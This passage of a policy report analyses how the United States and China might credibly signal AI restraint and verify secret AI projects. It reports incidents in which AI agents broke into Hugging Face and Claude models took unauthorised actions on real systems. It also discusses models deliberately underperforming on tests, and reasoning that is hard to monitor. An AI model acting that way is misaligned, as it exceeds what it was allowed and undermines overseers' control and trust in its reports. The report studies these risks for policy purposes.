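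In the terms of the example, all these legal measures increase the penalty for breaking the promise, but they are unlikely to raise it above 100. A reporting deadline would probably not stop a government on the verge of world dominance. The laws would be more useful against gradual changes of mind, since a president only half inclined to use force would face delay and argument at home.

### Pledges that would bite

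To reach a penalty of the right size, Patell and Guest turn to measures they admit are far outside ordinary national security policy. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Money is a poor choice because, if the holder returned it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then and attack.

AI chips suit the purpose better. The United States could keep many of them in a country it didn't control and still use them remotely. It would never need them back, so the pledge could last indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia rest on a similar idea, but the penalty there is for leaving an agreement to limit AI rather than for using AI to dominate.

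The size of the deposit remains a problem, because chips that are valuable today may be worth little to a much more advanced economy. The deposit could grow along with the economy. Patell and Guest also speculate about pledging things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant state might take its property back by force, but it would have to strike its main victim and the host at the same moment, before the host could destroy the chips.

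Another possibility is a mechanism that automatically destroys or locks important American assets if the United States strikes first, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But a false alarm might trigger an automatic penalty, and a rival could try to set it off by faking an American attack. Allowing someone to cancel the penalty would reduce that danger, but a dominant state could then threaten that person.

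### Removing the option

A promise is most reliable when the country making it can no longer break it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If China were confident that the United States could not threaten its survival, it would no longer matter to China who was president or how rich the United States had become.

The United States could, for example, build weapons that fire only when someone else has attacked, or missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace. The airspace rule is easier to trust because the missile only has to determine its own location. A weapon that has to judge whether an attack has begun could be fooled if its owner staged an attack or an enemy hid one. Either kind would reassure China only if it made up most of the American arsenal.

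The United States could try to guarantee that its AI lacked the abilities needed for dominance or would refuse to use them. It cannot yet do either reliably, and China would have to check the AI systems it knew about and look for hidden ones. Special hardware on chips might one day enforce such limits, but its designers think it could take several years to develop. Even a system with these limits would probably speed up scientific research, and people could turn the discoveries into weapons without its help.

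AI also helps to build its successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. People who worry about losing control of AI want to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A guarantee that nobody could remove would seriously conflict with safety because it would take that ability away, and the same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. The most convincing signal to China might therefore make an accident more likely for everyone.

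### Why doubt makes the task easier

Patell and Guest think it is more realistic to assume that China is unsure whether an American victory is coming, not certain of it as this report has assumed so far. Beijing may be unsure whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States would get one first, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten China's survival. In that case, restraint only has to reduce the danger enough that war no longer looks like the better option.

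In the earlier example, China waited only if it put the chance *p* that a dominant United States would turn on it at 25 percent or less. Suppose it now sees an 80 percent chance that dominance is possible and a 60 percent chance that the United States would reach it first, which together give a 48 percent chance of American dominance. China's expected loss from waiting is then 200 × 0.48 × *p*, which stays below its loss from war as long as *p* is no more than about 52 percent. The United States would only have to persuade China that an abuse of power was roughly as likely as not, rather than that it was probably harmless.

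If China also expected American dominance to be temporary, it would need reassurance only until it caught up. A deposit that lasted ten years might then be enough, even if nobody trusted it to last fifty.

Some signals could make restraint harder by removing China's doubt that the United States will become dominant. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that the United States was about to acquire them. Suppose such rules reduced China's estimate of *p* from 50 to 40 percent but raised its estimate of American dominance from 48 to 70 percent. The overall danger would rise from 24 to 28 percent, and a China that had been willing to wait would now prefer to attack. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because new rules are weak evidence of a weapon that could defeat a great power. Speeches about winning the race carry the same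 risk without reassuring China.

### What China could signal

Patell and Guest leave open how other countries might show restraint. China's position differs because it is behind. Americans worry more that China would use an American slowdown to overtake them, or attack American projects before those projects succeeded, than about what it would do with an advantage it already expects.

Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to preempt each other's progress in AI. The United States would publish its promise as a doctrine, which later officials would at least have to repudiate openly. China's leaders could reverse their promise more easily, since no independent legislature or court could stop them. But Quek cites research suggesting that authoritarian leaders also suffer politically at home when they back down from public commitments. Beijing would have more to lose from backing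 down if it made the same promise to trading partners it depends on.

Slowing down would be a stronger signal from China, particularly if American companies were also holding back, because that is when a state intent on overtaking its rival would give up the most by not racing. However, the United States would have to be able to see the slowdown. If a Chinese company secretly trained a model during the pause, trusting the signal would put the United States at a disadvantage.

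Some of the American proposals would work poorly for China. China could write sovereignty into the specifications of its models, but many of those models are open-weight, and anyone who downloads one can train the rule out. China also has too few advanced chips to leave many abroad as a pledge. A sacrifice is evidence of restraint only if a state without restraint would have been less willing to make it. Beijing made a sacrifice when it refused Nvidia's H200, but the refusal helped the domestic chip industry, so it is weak evidence of restraint.

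### The company pauses of 2026

American AI companies stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, it also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had "critical" hacking abilities.

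Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned runs, which used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), remained on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after strengthening its monitoring and the barriers between its models and the internet.

About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In a separate British government test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Axios' *Anthropic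 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

These pauses delayed both companies in a close commercial race, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". As signals to China, however, they were small sunk costs. Two weeks is between 6 and 12 percent of an American lead of four to eight months, so even a government that wanted dominance could have accepted the delay without putting the lead at serious risk. Such a government would also want to stop its AI from attacking targets nobody had chosen. And because Anthropic announced its pause afterwards, no foreign government could have responded to it or checked it at the time.

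The pauses are better evidence of fear than of goodwill, because two competitors decided within weeks of each other that some training was too dangerous to continue without better controls. Their decisions make it somewhat more likely that influential Americans see the payoffs as those of a trust dilemma. They are much weaker evidence of the US government's view, since Trump rejects a slowdown.

When Anthropic paused, it also called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Part of the reason appears in its later report on the incidents, where Anthropic admitted that checks before release had not revealed how badly its models could behave. An offer to accept limits if others do is more informative than a short pause, because an aggressive company would not want others to accept the offer. But Anthropic made this offer to other companies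 and included no terms that a Chinese laboratory could accept or refuse.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Six months before its pause, Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment appeared in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, but not in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

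The original pledge was an attempt by Anthropic to tie its own hands. The company would lose nothing if it kept the promise, and its reputation would suffer if it didn't. But Anthropic had written the rule and could rewrite it, so the only penalty was criticism, which the company evidently preferred to the risk of stopping while its rivals continued. This is close to the failure that Patell and Guest describe, in which a promise made under one set of conditions is no longer binding under another. It happened even though Anthropic's leadership hadn't changed and the company had built much of its reputation on caution.

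Anthropic at least changed the policy openly, so others could adjust their expectations. It then paused in the summer even though the old pledge no longer required it to. A Chinese official might conclude that American companies will stop when an accident frightens them, but that their promises to stop depend on how close the competition is. Amodei's rule about the lead implies roughly the same thing, and it gives China little reason to expect American restraint in a close race.

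### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

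A company that broke the accord would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could matter to a business with government contracts. But the president would have no reason to be angry if he wanted the company to go faster, so the accord would be weakest in the case China has reason to fear. Paying for auditors is an installment cost, but a small one, and careful companies might have paid it anyway.

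These measures also do not limit what the American government may do with AI. A company could have excellent controls and a diligent auditor and still build a system that gave Washington a decisive strategic advantage. Good controls would make that system more useful to whoever gave it orders. The accord might lower the risk of an accident that harmed China, which has some value to Beijing, but it hardly commits the United States to restraint towards China.

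### Who was meant to hear

None of these moves was addressed to Beijing. The companies were answering customers, regulators and critics after embarrassing incidents, Anthropic's revised policy concerned its competitors, and the accord was an agreement between Americans. The moves still have some value as evidence, because conduct that a company adopts for its own reasons is less likely to be staged for foreigners. But foreign observers have to guess what the conduct means, and in each case an innocent explanation and a competitive one fit about equally well.

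The messages that American officials addressed to Beijing came through the official dialogue, and most were statements that a government could make whether or not it meant them. Bessent described an understanding on human control of military decisions, for instance, but it has no agreed text, so neither government could easily show that the other had broken it. Neither government has announced the no-attack promise that Mazarr recommends. The United States would give up little by making that promise. To back it with something the United States would lose by breaking it, such as chips held by another country, a president would have to accept that American restraint needs proving.

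## Whether a secret project could be detected

If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would want to know that the other's declared data centres complied with the agreement and that the other had no undeclared ones. Checking declared data centres is mostly an engineering problem. It is harder to establish that there are no others, because inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know about, and a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

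In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that, with serious effort, governments could be able to check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. They were less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, since few armed forces would let a rival inspect their drones.

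So far the two governments have promised to keep people involved in military decisions, but outsiders can hardly observe whether they do. A limit on AI training in data centres would be easier to check.

### How good detection has to be

Detection can be far from perfect and still deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint pays 4 and racing alone pays 5. Suppose that a state secretly races while its rival holds back. If nobody notices, it gets 5. If the rival finds out, the rival starts racing too and each gets 2. Writing *d* for the chance of detection, cheating is worth:

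5 × (1 − *d*) + 2 × *d* = 5 − 3*d*

This falls below 4 once *d* exceeds one third, so a state that expected its cheating to go undetected three times in five would still do better to keep its promise.

The result assumes that the rival discovers the cheating early. If a country has already gained so much by cheating that its payoff when caught is 3.5, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to two thirds. If its payoff when caught is 4 or more, even certain detection does not deter it. The American lead is four to eight months on most tests, so inspectors with an even chance of finding a project in its first three months could be more valuable than inspectors certain to find it after three years.

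Detection also protects the state that keeps its word. Suppose that in the trust dilemma a state holding back alone had a 70 percent chance of noticing that its rival was racing in time to resume racing itself and get a payoff of 2. Holding back alone would then be worth 1.4 on average instead of 0, and the probability of the rival's restraint needed to justify holding back would fall from two thirds to about 38 percent. With inspections, two governments could therefore make a deal with much less trust.

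### Counting chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking these chips more promising than trying to spot secret data centres. Few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of them. Inspectors could also ignore phones and laptops, because the chips used for training are easy to tell from ordinary electronics. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of one Nvidia H100 at $40,000 and explains that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for it.

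Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown, would use this bottleneck. As *Introducing Plan A* describes it, both governments would order chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors at the factories would check where new chips went. Investigators would trace older chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two countries would then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect.

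Older chips would be the hardest to track, because smuggling has already left large gaps in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, but much smuggling goes unnoticed.

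That range would make declarations hard to verify at the start of any agreement. If China declared 500,000 smuggled chips, the number would fit Epoch's estimate whether it was true or China was hiding another million. However, researchers who relied on public evidence could account for nearly half of the median estimate. Two governments that opened their customs files and their companies' accounts to each other should do much better.

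Trade statistics provide another clue. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but two countries' customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. Epoch published this analysis in September 2026, more than eight months after the last of those shipments. By most estimates, that delay is as long as the whole American lead.

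### Checking Plan A's figures

Two of the figures that support Plan A are similar but measure different things. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives an estimate that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, and he assumes a determined government could keep the remaining 1.5 percent hidden.

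Alexander's 1.5 percent is a cautious reading of an estimate in the plan's own supplement on secret projects. The supplement considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that Washington carries out the plan competently. The supplement also notes that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains.

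Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit. That doesn't follow, because the supplement measures the hidden chips as a share of the world's supply. If China had a tenth of the world's AI computing power, 1.5 percent of the world total would be 15 percent of China's share, and American auditors could account for only 85 percent of it. The secret project would be no bigger, but a senator who had been told 98.5 percent might feel misled.

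The cost of monitoring looks modest. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that cost $10 billion. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a small part of what companies spend on AI. The estimate is rough because nobody has built this equipment at scale.

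### Electricity, images and people

A large project also needs a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a national project with the power of 27 million H100s would need 7.4 gigawatts, even with more efficient chips than today's. That is about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and the construction would be easy to see by satellite. The secret project in Plan A's scenario is far smaller, with roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the same efficiency, it would use about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Analysts could still notice such a site, but they would have to rule out many ordinary factories and data centres, and satellite images would not show what the computers inside were doing.

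No single source of evidence is enough, so the MIRI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues combines many. Intelligence agencies and police would compare supply-chain records, companies' compulsory reports, public information, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. The draft also includes challenge inspections, in which one side asks to visit a site it suspects. These would be useful because an intelligence agency often can't reveal how it learned about a building, whereas inspectors can report openly what they find there. A refusal would be suspicious, although a government might refuse only to protect other military secrets there.

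Hidden projects also need staff, and any of them might talk. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance per year of giving the rival credible evidence, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. Assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure, because a government would choose loyal people and threaten them all with the same punishment.

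The UN paper's four routes to verification are whistleblower protection, audits, and methods based on software and on hardware. For domestic rules, the AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might even be enough to check how a company divides its computing power, if the penalties were harsh. Between the two countries, whistleblowers would help Beijing more than Washington. American engineers can talk to journalists and Congress, while Friedman considers the Chinese system poorly suited to independent auditing and to honest disclosure of military work. Washington would therefore have to rely more on spies and on tracking chips and electricity use.

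### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose that American officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project. Their inspections find such a project 70 percent of the time when it exists, and raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. In 100 situations like this, the results would be:

| | Inspection finds nothing | Inspection raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
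| Secret project exists (20 cases) | 6 | 14 |
| No secret project (80 cases) | 76 | 4 |

Inspectors find nothing in 82 cases, and a project exists in 6 of them, so one clean inspection reduces the estimated probability of a project from 20 percent to about 7. A second clean inspection reduces it to about 2 percent, but only if it is independent of the first. If both relied on the same sales records, an error in those records would affect both, and the probability would stay close to 7 percent. A second check based on a different kind of evidence, such as electricity use, is therefore more useful than a repeat of the first.

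Alarms also need careful interpretation. In the table, 4 of the 18 alarms are false, so an alarm means a 78 percent chance that a project exists. If earlier inspections had already reduced the suspicion to 2 percent, an alarm would raise it only to about 22 percent, so the alarm would probably be false. An honest country that underwent ten independent inspections a year would have a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one false alarm that year. If either side treated every alarm as a breach, the agreement might collapse even though both countries were complying.

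These rates are invented. No country has yet inspected another's data centres to enforce a limit on AI, so nobody knows whether 70 percent is optimistic.

### What declared chips are doing

Inspectors can count the chips at a declared data centre, but they also have to learn what the chips are used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for users. Scher and colleagues would begin by establishing which of the two the chips are doing.

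One method is to record the data that enters and leaves each group of chips, then repeat a random sample of the calculations on a separate computer and see whether the results match. If the inspectors repeat one calculation in every thousand, an operator who slips in 1,000 forbidden ones has a 37 percent chance of escaping notice, and one who slips in 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. Training a large model would take far more than 5,000 calculations. But the method requires computers that give exactly the same answer each time, and the two sides would have to agree on who owned the checking computer, because one that the inspectors trusted could leak the operator's secrets to them.

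Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both countries have verified. Special devices in each monitored site would supply the evidence, and the shared centre would analyse it without exposing private information to the other side. Both the devices and the shared centre have yet to be built. Other tools are further from use:

| Tool | Purpose | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Slow down training while letting companies serve users | Nobody has measured how well this works in the largest data centres |
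| Memory wiping | Erase partly trained models | One early test took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing the model | In one small experiment, the proof took over a million times as long as the calculation |

Predictions about when such tools will be ready assume an effort that governments have not begun. *Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. Friedman points to a less optimistic assessment by Plan A's own team, which concedes that many essential systems do not exist and lists work on physical inspection, honest reporting, large-scale monitoring and leak prevention as either not started or not on track. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to nearly complete coverage of the world's chips in about three years.

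Friedman also objects to calling the system "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the rules for classifying their findings, and trust that the other side wasn't using inspections to spy. He is right, but trusting equipment that both sides had tested would still be a large improvement over trusting a rival's intentions.

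A government that wanted an agreement before the tools were ready could choose a cruder rule. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose a temporary pause on its own companies with hardly any preparation, because a rule that devotes all computing power to serving customers is simpler to enforce than one that allows some training. Such a rule would probably also be simpler to enforce at declared sites under an international agreement, but not at undeclared ones.

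### Why stricter limits need a better count

If governments do not restrict research, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would be too small to matter much. A strict agreement would make it relatively larger by holding everyone else back. The AI Futures Project's suggested rules for American companies leave 5 percent of their computing power for capability research (work that makes AI more powerful). If every declared site in the world followed that limit and the secret project spent all its computing power on capability research, it would have about 30 percent as much computing power for that research as all the declared sites combined.

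| Share that declared sites may spend on capability research | Permitted research, as a share of all computing power | Secret project compared with permitted research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 30% |
| 1% | 1% | 150% |

At a 5 percent allowance, the hidden chips equal about 30 percent of the computing power left for open capability research. If ten companies shared the allowance equally, the secret project would have three times as much computing power as each company. The AI Futures Project also assumes that permitted safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. That would reduce the secret project's relative size to about 15 percent, still ten times its share of the chips.

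This makes it harder to be sure that a secret project would fall behind. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the declared ones, and Alexander reports that it would need more than a decade to produce runaway AI improvement. Plan A helps keep such a project behind by letting the declared sites grow. Under a complete halt, such as the MIRI draft's, declared companies would stop advancing, and any progress by a secret project would reduce their lead.

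The MIRI limit is also very low compared with what a hidden stock of chips could do. Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, or roughly 10²⁰ per chip per day. At that rate, 100 chips costing around $4 million in total could take about three months to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the beginning of 2029, 1.5 percent of which would be 3 million.

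No realistic count of chips could rule out every breach of such a limit. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set it low, and a model slightly above it would be no more powerful than some that people already use, so inspectors mainly need to find projects far above the limit. If progress in training methods made a model trained with 10²⁴ operations dangerous, that margin would disappear. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts a similar weakness. It uses limits on computing power instead of direct judgements of safety, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to make them.

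### Two kinds of arms control

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles and missile defences, and both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapon. The nuclear agreements limited large objects such as silos, submarines and radars, which each side could check by satellite. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Later treaties added exchanges of data and visits to bases. New START, in force from 2011, allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

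The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected this, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

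In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for six years before admitting it, but it could not deny that the radar existed. By contrast, satellites could not distinguish a biological weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

Training a leading AI model today is closer to the nuclear case because it needs scarce chips, large buildings and a great deal of power. But how the machines are used is harder to establish, as in the biological case, because the same machines can serve customers or train a forbidden model. An AI agreement that relied on satellites alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, which is why the monitoring devices matter so much.

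The Soviet programme also counts against relying on whistleblowers. It had tens of thousands of employees, so even a tiny yearly chance of each one defecting should have revealed it quickly, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior scientist exposed it. Detecting a secret AI project that late would be useless. Still, the undetected cheating was less disastrous than it might have been, because American nuclear weapons continued to deter an attack even though the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. A secret AI project would be similarly tolerable if it could not overcome that deterrent, so the standard of inspection that a government needs depends on how much it fears a decisive strategic advantage.

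### Research that needs few chips

All these methods work best on projects that need a lot of computing power. Some critics expect the most dangerous discoveries to come from research that needs very little of it. One reader replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that researchers would probably find a far more efficient way for machines to learn, which could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would not stop that research, and inspectors counting chips would not detect it. He wanted governments to restrict who could learn about and share advanced methods, as they do with nuclear weapons.

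Defenders of Plan A replied that the critic had overstated the danger. One estimated that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas at scale. Another pointed out that the plan already tries to slow research on methods. If the 90 percent estimate is roughly right, controlling chips would slow most of this research too. But this is one commenter's estimate, and the other 10 percent could still include the breakthrough the critic fears.

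Even without a breakthrough, ordinary progress in training methods makes inspections less effective over time. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about 100, too few for a satellite or an electricity company to notice. The MIRI draft's bans on research are meant to slow this progress, but Scher and colleagues would enforce them through interviews and whistleblowers. That kind of evidence took a long time to expose the Soviet programme.

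Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion would roughly reverse Plan A, which lets the world's computing power grow while holding back research on methods. He would heavily restrict the supply of chips and accept that methods would improve, and he thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. His version would be easier to check, because governments can count chips far more easily than ideas, but it would also give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

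Someone in the same discussion asked what would happen if researchers found a very efficient method and only the American and Chinese governments knew about it. Each could then build superintelligence without the other noticing. Inspections would no longer deter cheating, and the agreement would last only if each government feared superintelligence enough not to build it, even while suspecting that the other was doing so.

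## Whether openness about the pace of development calms a rival

Governments can use inspections and chip counts to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Even without an agreement, they want to know how quickly the rival's AI is improving. If the United States and China both published how fast they were moving, each might find that it had less to fear than it thought. But the country that was behind might also find that the gap was small, and speed up.

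### What a country could disclose

The most direct measure of pace is how capable a company's unreleased models are. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors score these models on a general measure such as Epoch's index, ideally with some unpublished tests so that companies can't easily train for them. Companies could also report how much of their computing power goes to research, and how much of the research is done by AI systems. The second figure is hard to define, because an AI might write most of a company's code while people still decide which experiments to run.

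Another useful figure is the lag between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. If a company kept its best model back for half a year, a rival that could test only its public models would underestimate its progress. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the company used it to build the next one.

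Companies used to publish much more about their models. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish such details again and to report how far they have automated their research. They think publishing general measures of progress would not shift the balance between the United States and China, because most leading companies in both countries probably know them already, but they would be more careful about disclosing a new breakthrough that foreign companies lacked.

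### How the figures could expose hidden work

Anyone who invents one figure must make the others consistent with it. Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 advanced chips for research for 30 days. At the rate used earlier, about 10²⁰ operations per chip per day, those chips could have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If auditors calculate from a new model's size and training data that training it took 10²⁶ operations, the company must have used chips it did not declare.

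Auditors could also look for sudden jumps in scores. On Epoch's index, for example, a rise of 7 points in a month would equal half a year's normal progress. Such a jump would justify questions but prove little, because a single score is so uncertain and the company might have found a better training method.

Missing researchers are another clue to secret work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, recount that American scientists began to conceal their work on nuclear fission around 1940, as a bomb came to seem possible. An attentive foreign government could have learned something from their silence. If a country's best AI researchers left their companies today and stopped publishing, a rival would want to know where they had gone. The rival would also be suspicious if the country's military systems showed abilities that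 no declared model had.

These methods detect a secret project only if it takes resources from declared work or passes results back to that work. A government could run one with smuggled chips and separate staff and still publish accurate figures about everything else. Companies could also deliberately make their models perform badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, but they would need access to the model itself.

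### Plan A's research transparency

Plan A, the proposal for a joint slowdown, would go much further and immediately open nearly all AI research to everyone, a policy called total research transparency. It would separate data centres that only run approved models from those where companies develop new ones. Each development site would keep two sets of records. One would hold the model weights, some training data and a few other secrets, and nobody could read it directly. The other would hold everything else, including code, experiments and the written reasoning of AI systems.

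Anyone could request material from the second set, and anything that left the site would also go into a free public database. The public could buy computing time at the site and run experiments on partly trained models, as the company's own researchers do.

To protect the weights, the plan limits the flow of information to the public to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model. If he could hide the stolen data in only 1 percent of the traffic, he would need more than six years.

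A member of METR's staff explained the appeal of research transparency in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had just spent months investigating the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to justify in advance why each fact it hoped to publish mattered to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of the writer compared the investigation to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. Company lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers. Because the companies could also remove information before publication, only a small group inside METR saw everything for several months. When more people could discuss the findings, they raised many points the group had not considered.

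Open research would let outsiders notice problems nobody had thought to ask about. It would also make vague rules easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, and several have admitted training on it by accident. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, but competitors who could see the training would soon object to an obvious breach.

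The same openness would help Washington and Beijing check each other. A government that wanted to misuse a declared data centre might outwit a small team of overworked inspectors, but it would find it much harder to predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in the records. Those outsiders could also search for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions that make an AI favour the company or government that trained it.

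Plan A acknowledges that openness could discourage some useful work. Companies might avoid testing for dangerous behaviour if they had to publish embarrassing results. But Plan A treats bad regulation as a greater danger than secret projects, and expects regulators to make fewer mistakes when independent scientists can see the evidence. At present, the people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that regulators are trying to control.

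### Taking the profit out of new methods

Openness could also slow the race by reducing what companies gain from research. Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to develop. It would bring a company $500 million if competitors didn't have it, but only $50 million if they could use it immediately. A company would therefore develop the method only if it could keep it secret.

The argument for openness matters most for methods that are profitable but dangerous. Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in streams of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", might be more capable but harder to monitor. Many researchers would prefer that nobody built one, but each company has a reason to try in case another succeeds first. If all research were public, each company could see that the others were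 not trying and would gain no lasting advantage by trying itself.

The AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation use the same idea on a smaller scale. Companies would have to use part of their computing power for safety research and publish the results, with some exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would be using its own computing power and sharing the benefit with its competitors, so inspectors would not need to decide whether each experiment improved safety or capability. The requirement would start at about 5 percent of computing power, in case companies used that whole share to make AI more capable.

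The argument for compulsory publication is weaker between countries, because a shared method is worth more to whoever has more chips. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one. A method that doubles what each chip can do gives them the equivalent of twenty and two, so the United States may still want to find it even if it has to share it. A government that wants military power rather than sales could also do its research at a secret site and publish nothing, so compulsory publication would mainly restrain companies working in declared data centres.

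### When openness exposes a country to attack

States have mostly armed without agreed limits, even though arms races cost them a great deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough for its rival to detect cheating, but the same information may help the rival attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness lets the rival detect cheating without helping it too much in an attack.

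In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint was worth 4, and a rival could deter cheating only if it had more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The figures below are invented.

| What a state reveals | Chance that its rival detects cheating | Rival's payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | 15% | 3 |
| Scores and supervised visits | 45% | 3.6 |
| Full access to networks and staff | 75% | 4.5 |

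Only the middle level of openness, supervised visits, can support an agreement. With scores alone, cheating would have a higher payoff than complying, and with full access, the rival would do better to attack than to keep its word. If supervised visits raised the payoff from attacking to 4.2, no level of openness would support an agreement.

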